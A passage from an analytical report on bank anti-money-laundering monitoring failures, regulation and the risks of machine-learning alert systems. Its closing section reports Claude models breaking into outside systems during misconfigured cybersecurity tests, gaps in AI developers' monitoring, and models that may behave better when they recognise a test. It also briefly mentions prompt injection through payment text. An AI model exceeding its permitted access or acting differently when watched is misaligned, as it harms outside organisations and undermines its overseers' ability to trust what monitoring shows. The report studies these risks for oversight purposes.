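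The cases give the objection little support. TD Bank left its scenarios unchanged because of its budget and two delayed software projects, and Bank of America kept its threshold for more than three years after tests had shown the problem. But if validation only slowed a bank down, that bank might never appear in an enforcement order.

A sensible compromise would let a bank lower an alert threshold at once and test the change afterwards, but require evidence before it raises a threshold or closes more alerts automatically. A lower threshold catches everything the old one did and more, so the main danger is a backlog. With a higher threshold or more automatic closures, the bank may miss crimes that nobody will count.

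### New York's Part 504

Part 504, a rule from New York's financial regulator, has applied specifically to transaction monitoring and sanctions screening since January 2017. It requires firms to identify every source of relevant data, check that the data arrives complete and accurate, and test the system end to end before and after launch. The tests must cover transaction codes and how data is mapped between systems, as well as the detection rules. Firms must also keep reviewing their scenarios and thresholds, and document any part of the programme that needs material improvement. By 15 April each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that the firm complies.

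These duties match the most common faults in the record unusually well. A proper test of data mapping would have exposed TD Bank's missing transaction codes, UBS's shortened label and Metro's mismatched dates. But Part 504 covers only firms that New York charters or licenses, and every US bank among the 22 firms had a federal charter.

Certification is a weaker tool than the testing behind it. JPMorgan's managers believed their data was complete, so they could have signed in good faith. In August 2022 New York fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million, partly because it had certified compliance when its monitoring was inadequate. Certification is most useful when somebody already knows of a fault, because it gives the person signing a reason to ask about problems and gives staff a reason to report them.

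The first draft of the rule, from December 2015, would also have banned firms from changing their monitoring on the grounds that they lacked the staff to review the alerts. That would have made U.S. Bank's practice an explicit violation at any firm the rule covered. New York dropped the ban from the final version, along with a warning that officers who certified falsely could face criminal penalties.

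### Independent audit

US banks must have their anti-money-laundering programmes independently tested. The auditors in these cases often tested the wrong things. At TD Bank, they concentrated on existing monitoring scenarios and missed the payments that no scenario covered.

Checking whether a few real transactions appear in the system would have exposed JPMorgan's gap, and it would also have worked at other firms. If a share q of transactions is missing, the chance that n randomly chosen transactions are all present is (1 − q)^n. The table gives the smallest n that brings this chance down to 5% or less, so auditors have at least a 95% chance of finding a missing transaction.

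| Where records were missing | Share missing | Transactions to trace |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's worst exchange | Over 99% | 1 |
| TD Bank | 92% | 2 |
| Metro Bank | About 6% | 49 |
| UBS's foreign-currency wires | About 5% | 59 |

The auditors have to draw the transactions from the ledger or an outside record, with a separate sample for each product. The 59 transactions in the UBS sample would have to be foreign-currency wires, since a general sample of payments might contain hardly any. The test would have found nothing at Coinbase, because the transactions did reach the system.

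### Monitors, lookbacks and limits on growth

Regulators impose these remedies after finding a failure, so the remedies could have caught only a second fault or an unfinished repair. That would still have been useful, because many firms broke promises.

An outside monitor reports to the authorities as well as to the firm. TD Bank accepted one for three years under its plea agreement and one for four years under FinCEN's order. A monitor at UBS after the 2018 settlement would probably have told FinCEN within months that the new system was late. But outside reviewers cannot make a bank work faster. Bank of America had to hire consultants under its 2024 order, and the OCC still found in 2026 that the bank had completed few of the significant steps.

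A lookback measures the damage from a fault but can begin only after somebody has found it. It is also limited by its scope and the data the firm has kept, which were the weak points at Bank of America (over its payment directory) and at ING.

Limits on growth do not detect failures either, but they make it expensive for a bank to delay fixing them. TD Bank had let its assets grow while it held compliance spending flat, and the OCC's cap on assets took away the reward for doing so. The threat is credible because such caps can last for years, as Wells Fargo's did from 2018 until June 2025. The OCC also required TD Bank to obtain its agreement before adding riskier products. Had that condition applied in 2017, the bank would have had to explain how it meant to monitor Zelle before launching the service, which might have prevented a failure.

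A growth limit also works only if someone enforces it, and Starling and Monzo failed to enforce their bans on new high-risk customers.

### Liability and rewards for individuals

Personal penalties target faults that managers know about. FinCEN's penalty on Michael LaFontaine of U.S. Bank is the clearest example, but it came about six years after the bank removed its last caps. A manager deciding on a hiring budget may not worry much about a modest fine that far off. Personal liability can also discourage people from writing things down, as the prospect of OCC scrutiny did with U.S. Bank's minutes.

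Rewards also encourage insiders to report what they know. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed rules for an existing whistleblower programme. According to Gibson Dunn, someone whose original information leads to a penalty of more than $1 million could receive up to 30% of what the government collects. For a penalty as large as the $1.3 billion FinCEN imposed on TD Bank, the reward could reach $390 million. Compliance and audit staff would qualify after waiting 120 days, which gives the firm time to report the problem itself.

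Junior staff at TD Bank, U.S. Bank and Metro understood at least part of the fault years before any regulator did, so rewards for reporting it might have shortened some of the longest cases. Rewards would not have helped with JPMorgan's orders, because nobody there had anything to report.

### FinCEN's proposed programme rule

On 7 April 2026, FinCEN proposed to rewrite the rules for anti-money-laundering programmes and withdrew its 2024 proposal, which critics had called too prescriptive. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) quotes the Treasury secretary's complaint that supervisors too often took a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". FinCEN now wants programmes judged on whether they are effective.

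FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) distinguishes between "establishing" a programme and "maintaining" it. A bank establishes a programme by designing it around its own risks, with internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer in the United States and staff training. It maintains the programme by carrying it out. If a bank has properly established its programme, FinCEN would generally act only over a significant or systemic failure to maintain it.

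Several other changes bear on faulty software:

- Every firm would need a documented process for assessing its risks, and would have to update it promptly after a significant change.
- Auditors would use objective criteria and could not replace the firm's judgement with their own.
- Bank supervisors would normally give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a significant action over money laundering.
- In deciding whether to act, FinCEN would consider how useful a bank's information is to law enforcement, and whether it uses tools such as AI that demonstrate the programme's effectiveness.

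The comment period closed on 9 June. In August, BDO (2026) reported that FinCEN had set no date for a final rule and that firms would have about 12 months to comply once it did. FinCEN does not appear to have finished the rule by early December. According to BDO, the Federal Reserve's separate July proposal omits the notice to FinCEN.

### Easier or harder to enforce

Most commentators expect the rule to protect banks. BakerHostetler's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* concludes that the rule would narrow their exposure to enforcement. Gibson Dunn quotes FinCEN's assurance that it does not contemplate "regulatory second-guessing" of reasonable decisions about resources. A bank could cite that assurance to defend a flat compliance budget. U.S. Bank would have had trouble doing so, because its own below-threshold tests make its budget decision hard to call reasonable.

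*Old Wine New Bottles*, a 2026 post on the legal blog Subject to Inquiry, argues that many of the core elements restate existing law and supervisory practice.

The rule could even help regulators in some cases, because the "significant or systemic" test protects only a bank that has established its programme properly, which includes updating it as risks change. TD Bank added no scenarios for years while its business changed, and American Express based its risk assessment on the wrong products. Regulators could describe both as design failures, so they would not need to show that the failures were significant or systemic.

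Coding errors would be more open to dispute. Metro's written rules were sound, but its software left out about 6% of transactions from the first day. Under the American proposal, a bank in that position would call this a maintenance failure and argue that 6% is not systemic, while a regulator would answer that a system built with the error never matched its design. The higher standard would also apply only to banks, so brokers such as UBS and Canaccord could not rely on it. Nor would it cover sanctions or trade surveillance, which come under other laws.

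The larger risk is in how FinCEN measures effectiveness. Useful reports show only what a bank caught, so a bank that sends excellent reports from the part of its business it monitors could score well even if it doesn't monitor the rest. FinCEN would need some evidence about what the bank missed, such as reconciled counts or below-threshold samples, before calling its programme effective.

Pressure in the other direction is growing. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, arguing that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards,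 and two other bodies concluded that the United States was falling short against money laundering. FinCEN has also continued to impose large penalties despite the pending proposal, which came six months before the Bank of America case.

### The EU, Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as scoring people's creditworthiness. That category expressly excludes detecting financial fraud and does not list monitoring for money laundering. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, sets more relevant limits. Firms may use AI in customer checks, but a decision to refuse or end a customer relationship needs meaningful human intervention, and the customer can ask for an explanation. Bank of America's automatic freezes had neither safeguard. The new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, which began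 work in 2025, is due to supervise about 40 of the riskiest firms directly from 2028. Until then national supervisors remain in charge, as in the bunq case, where the court left the choice of method to the bank.

Britain relies mainly on general duties and on senior managers' personal responsibility. Since May 2024 the Bank of England has applied model-risk principles to banks that use their own models to calculate capital, and each must name a senior manager responsible for them. Those banks should also consider applying the principles to complex rule-based systems that affect important decisions, even if these do not count as models. American guidance no longer covers many of these systems.

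Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines in November 2025 under which all financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI, rate how much harm each use could do, and apply controls to match. Hong Kong's central bank has pressed banks to adopt AI. In September 2024, it told them to study the use of AI in monitoring for suspicious activity and to submit a plan by the end of March 2025.

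## What the failures predict for machine-learning systems

Regulators have not traced any of the 26 faults to a learned model, so any conclusions drawn from the enforcement record about banks that replace their rules with machine learning are predictions. These predictions are strongest where a learned model relies on the same parts as a rule-based system, such as a data feed and a threshold.

### A score still needs a threshold

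A learned model gives each customer or payment a score, and the bank must set the threshold for investigating. Banks that adopt such models will therefore probably keep missing reportable activity just below the threshold, as Bank of America did. Language models have the same problem. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, had eight of them compare names and addresses. Each returned a score from 0 to 100, and somebody still had to choose the minimum score that counted as a match.

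A threshold that does well in testing may also produce an unexpected number of alerts in use. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency screening, examines this with 323 million Ethereum addresses. A firm willing to flag one address in 1,000 would expect about 323,000 alerts. If it estimates the threshold from a sample instead of from the scores of the whole population, the number of alerts shifts by thousands.

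Retraining a model can change how many customers score above a threshold, even if nobody changes the threshold. Suppose 900 customers score above 80. After retraining, only 600 do, because the new model spreads its scores differently. If the bank keeps its threshold at 80, investigators will review 300 fewer customers, although nobody decided to drop them. The bank therefore needs to repeat its below-threshold tests whenever it retrains the model.

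A good model may still miss less than rules that produce the same number of alerts, because it ranks customers better. But better ranking does not help if managers keep a threshold after their own tests have shown it to be flawed, or if alerts expire unread, as Event Processor's did.

### Models that learn the past

A model trained on old cases learns what crime looked like when those cases were labelled. The Ethereum paper notes that public lists of suspect addresses lag behind the activity they describe by months or years. Learned models will therefore drift, and this may be harder to see than with rules because a learned model's assumptions are not written down. Anyone at TD Bank could compare a $10,000 scenario with Zelle's limits.

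*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* treats drift as continuous, since harvests, holidays, new products and adapting criminals change how people use their accounts. It recommends recalibrating models on a schedule that supervisors can audit.

Retraining is an advantage because a bank can update a model without designing each new rule by hand. TD Bank took 28 months to introduce one Zelle scenario, but most of that delay came from budgets and software projects, which can postpone retraining too. Retraining also helps only with changes that appear in the labels.

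### Data that never arrives

The safest prediction is that missing data will harm learned models at least as much as rule-based ones. A model cannot score an order that never reaches it, so JPMorgan's gap would have been just as large with any model.

Machine learning may make some gaps harder to notice. At Commonwealth Bank, some scenarios skipped accounts whose type was blank. Developers of learned models often fill a blank with the most common value so that the model can produce a score. If the bank had used such a model, every account would have had a score, some of them wrong, and a search for unscored accounts would have found nothing. A bank should count the blanks before filling them.

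Language-model agents gather their own evidence, so they can also lose data during the search. An agent tracing stolen cryptocurrency has to retrieve a transfer before reporting it. *AMLBench* (2026), a set of 24 real cases for testing such agents, therefore measures separately how many relevant transfers an agent retrieves and how many of those it includes in its final submission. Its largest case has about 2.62 million transfer records, far more than an agent can read in the main test's 50 rounds of searching.

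An agent may also treat an empty search as proof of innocence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes agents that review cybersecurity alerts and must distinguish evidence of harmless activity from a search that returned nothing. Banks need to make the same distinction. At the British firm that never switched on its news feed, an agent looking for news around a suspicious trade would never have found any.

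### Customers nobody investigated

Banks learn an outcome only for the customers they investigate. *AMLgentex* notes that even when a reported case ends in a conviction, the bank rarely finds out promptly, if at all. It adds that monitoring systems may flag accounts because of their links to high-risk customers or firms, so some labels reflect guilt by association.

Retraining on such labels can confirm an old blind spot. Suppose a bank's rules covered cash but not a payment app. Its first learned model, trained on the cases those rules produced, gives cash businesses the highest scores. Investigators have time for 400 reviews a month, and all the figures are invented:

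| | Cash businesses | Payment-app users |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Customers with reportable activity each month | 100 | 100 |
| Customers investigated | 400 | 0 |
| Reports filed | 60 | 0 |
| True rate of reportable activity | 1% | 1% |
| Rate in the training data, if uninvestigated customers count as innocent | 0.6% | 0% |

The bank catches 60 of 200 reportable customers, a recall of 30%. But if its developers test the model against the bank's own labels, which record only those 60 cases, the model's recall will look like 100% because it flagged all of them.

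The retrained model sends every review to cash businesses again. After a year, the training data holds 120,000 monthly records of app users without a single report, which looks like strong evidence that app users are safe. Leaving uninvestigated customers out of the training data would remove the false zeros, but the model would still have no outcomes for app users, so its scores for them would be guesswork.

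Random reviews break the loop. Suppose the bank spends 100 of its 400 monthly reviews on randomly chosen app users:

- expected reportable customers found per month = 100 × 1% = 1
- chance of finding none in one month = 0.99^100 ≈ 37%
- chance of finding none in six months = 0.99^600 ≈ 0.2%

After six months the bank has probably found about six reportable app users. That is too few to train a model well, but an investigator can study them. Suppose five of the six received many small payments and sent the money on within an hour, and 250 app users do this each month. If the other reportable app users behave similarly, about 83 of the 250 are reportable. Reviewing this group would have a yield of 33%, more than twice the 15% from cash businesses.

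This means the bank does fewer reviews of cash businesses. If 8% of the 100 reviews it gives up would have led to a suspicious activity report (SAR), the bank loses eight reports a month and gains one. A manager who looks only at this month's SAR yield will want to stop.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes the same problem in insurance, and argues that investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to predicted risk, so that a claim with a 40% predicted risk is eight times as likely to be picked as one with 5%. In simulations, models trained this way appeared to learn the right pattern over time, though the paper offers no proof. The method would not help the bank in the example, because its app users have a predicted risk of zero and would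 never be picked. The bank would need to give every customer some minimum chance of selection.

Random selection may not be the best way to choose transactions for training a model. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites an experiment on credit card data in which the model learned most from labels on the transactions most likely to be fraudulent. When fraud is rare, random choices produce few examples of it. In *Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2020), by contrast, random selection did about as well as more complex strategies, and one model performed as well with 1,500 labels as with 30,000. Banks would still need random reviews in either case, mainly to reveal blind spots rather than to train the model efficiently.

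Automatic blocking creates the opposite error. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that a firm that refuses to open an account never learns whether the applicant was a fraudster. Later models may then be trained on the refusal as if it were a confirmed fraud. A model trained on Bank of America's benefit-card decisions would have learned from about 188,000 wrongly rejected claims.

### Language models that review alerts

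Alert suppression will probably continue, but it will be harder to find. U.S. Bank's cap was a number an examiner could ask about. A triage system like Community Federal's closes alerts one at a time, so the limit exists only as the combined effect of its decisions. AML Watcher, which sells screening software, advertises automatic clearing of low-confidence alerts with a documented rationale. It also says that final decisions remain with analysts, but analysts can't make decisions about alerts they never see.

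The reasons for suppressing alerts have not changed either. According to the Rwandan paper, a bank cannot operate a system whose alerts exceed its investigators' capacity. That is true in practice, but the same reasoning led U.S. Bank to cap its alerts.

An experiment by Allen and Hatfield, both of the Federal Reserve Board, shows why banks will want language models anyway. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They paired each with an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a plausible variation that should match and a similar entry that should not, which gave 2,756 comparisons per model. For example, "Mellat Insurance Company" should match "Mellat Ins. Co." but not "Mellot Insurance Corp." On average, the four larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy-matching method and found 11% more of the true matches. The four smaller ones found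 as many matches and cut false positives by 80%.

Half of the test pairs were true matches, but almost none are in real screening, so a much smaller share of a bank's alerts would be correct than in the test. The study also excluded people's names, partly because transliteration raises separate problems, so we can learn little from it about the error at Bank of Scotland. Another language model, GPT-4o, generated the variations, and the researchers then checked them.

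The language models were also more than 10,000 times slower than fuzzy matching. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose letting exact and fuzzy matching settle the easy cases and sending only uncertain ones to a language model, which cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy. But a pair that fuzzy matching scores as a clear non-match never reaches the language model. In the earlier illustration, "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." were only 40% similar before anyone prepared the names, so a system that treated 40% as a clear non-match would still have missed the company, as Apple did.

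Language models did less well on money-laundering alerts. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) compares methods by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect system. The rules in the test had a precision of 18% and a recall of 78%:

- F1 = 2 × 0.18 × 0.78 / (0.18 + 0.78) ≈ 0.29

A conventional learned model scored 0.51, and one that also used the links between accounts scored 0.56. Language models alone were not competitive. The best system made a language model retrieve evidence and then checked its answers.

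A bank should be careful with this measure. A model with 60% precision and 45% recall would also score 0.51, although it would miss 55% of the suspicious alerts, compared with 22% for the rules. The recall here also covers only alerts that an earlier system had raised.

Language models can fail at longer investigations too. Investigators from the AI safety organisations Redwood Research and METR used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the logs of a hacking incident involving other AI agents. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the analysis agents repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and were overconfident. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

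### A few suppliers for many banks

Only one of the 26 faults clearly fits the definition of vendor opacity, so the record gives limited support for predicting more such faults. The main reason to expect more is that many banks will rent models from a few developers. Allen and Hatfield accessed all eight of their models through a single Amazon cloud service.

When a supplier updates a rented model, the same input can get a different score. If a true match scored 86 before the update and 83 after it, every bank using the model with a threshold of 85 would miss the match. Each bank might discover this separately, as the clients of a faulty screening product do now.

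Banks can limit the risk by rerunning a fixed set of planted names or past alerts after every update and not going live until the results hold up. They can also download some smaller models, run them on their own computers and decide when to change versions. This is more practical because the smaller models in the Federal Reserve study did well.

### Explanations, reviewers and evasion

A language model can write a fluent reason for closing any alert, and a reviewer may find it hard to tell whether that reason affected the decision. When bunq's staff cleared incoming payments as "regular business expenses", the central bank could see that the comment was wrong, but a model's comment is more likely to fit the file. The Rwandan paper recommends basing every alert on observable behaviour, such as a sixfold rise in the hourly rate of transactions followed by payments to seven new recipients within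 half an hour. A bank should also base every decision to close an alert on observable behaviour.

It can also change the fact an explanation relies on and run the alert again. Suppose a model's explanation for closing an alert is that the money came from the customer's employer. If testers replace the employer with an unknown company and the model still closes the alert, the employer was probably not the deciding reason.

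Reviewers may also defer to the software. Suppose it wrongly recommends closing 100 alerts, and reviewers would catch 80 of these errors if they examined every alert themselves. If they accept three-quarters of the recommendations without examining the alerts, they catch only 20. A bank can measure how much its reviewers defer by planting alerts with wrong recommendations. It should compare the result with how well its staff do without the software. They may not do well, judging by the alerts that ING's staff dismissed.

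Criminals will adapt to learned models as they do to rules. They can send varied payments through many accounts and note which accounts the bank closes. Customers also write the text that accompanies a payment, so if a language model reads it, they could insert instructions to the model. This prediction has the least support in the enforcement record, where firms mostly failed without being outwitted.

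### Developers who monitor their own models

AI developers face a similar problem when they check their own models for dangerous behaviour. The models produce far more than people can read, so software reviews the transcripts and passes a small share on to them. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes both automated monitoring after the fact and classifiers that can block actions.

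Incomplete coverage has already been a weak point in monitoring AI systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. An AI agent that helped select the transcripts had missed a set containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling files for METR. JPMorgan's staff had also found their gap while doing other work.

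Anthropic then ran what a bank would call a lookback, over roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring but limited evidence that it missed nothing comparable, because a search with only a 50% chance of catching each such incident, independently of the others, would still find all four about 6% of the time.

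Below-threshold testing would not rule out missed incidents. If reviewers read 3,000 of the 472 million unflagged transcripts at random and found nothing, there could still be as many as 472,000 incidents among the rest. For behaviour this rare, reviewers need planted cases and a complete inventory of what the monitoring should cover. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another gap that the company disclosed, in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

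In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's evidence on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

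An outsider cannot tell from a list of controls what they catch. That is why the withheld examples mattered, as did the thresholds TD Bank left out when it cited its Zelle scenarios to a regulator. Developers can also read too much into missing data. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" in an earlier report.

The comparison with banks is limited because AI developers have weaker legal duties. Some American states now require developers to report serious safety incidents, but a bank must report even activity it only has reason to suspect. A bank supervisor can also demand records and restrict growth. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*,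 replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The banking cases support that objection, since TD Bank and Bank of America moved slowly even under regulators who could penalise them. They also show that access can help, since an examiner who had once worked at U.S. Bank uncovered its caps.

Outsiders also see less of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Bank regulators also leave things out, but the SEC published Event Processor's threshold of 20. When METR disagrees with a developer, it can do little more than say so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold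 for their ability to speed up AI research, but the company remained free to disagree.

Reporting on the risks of AI models also has a very short history. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) covers the risk of sabotage by the company's models and describes itself as practice for possible future obligations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its first joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was also a pilot. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because developers do not make standardised claims about safety and nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Bank examiners, by contrast, can compare a monitoring system with a written legal duty.

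The largest difference from compliance systems is that an AI model may notice it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. A planted-name test avoids this problem because a name on a sanctions list stays the same whether or not someone is testing. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the benchmarks. Developers can sample transcripts of ordinary work instead of staging tests, but dangerous behaviour may be too rare in ordinary work to appear in a sample of practical size.
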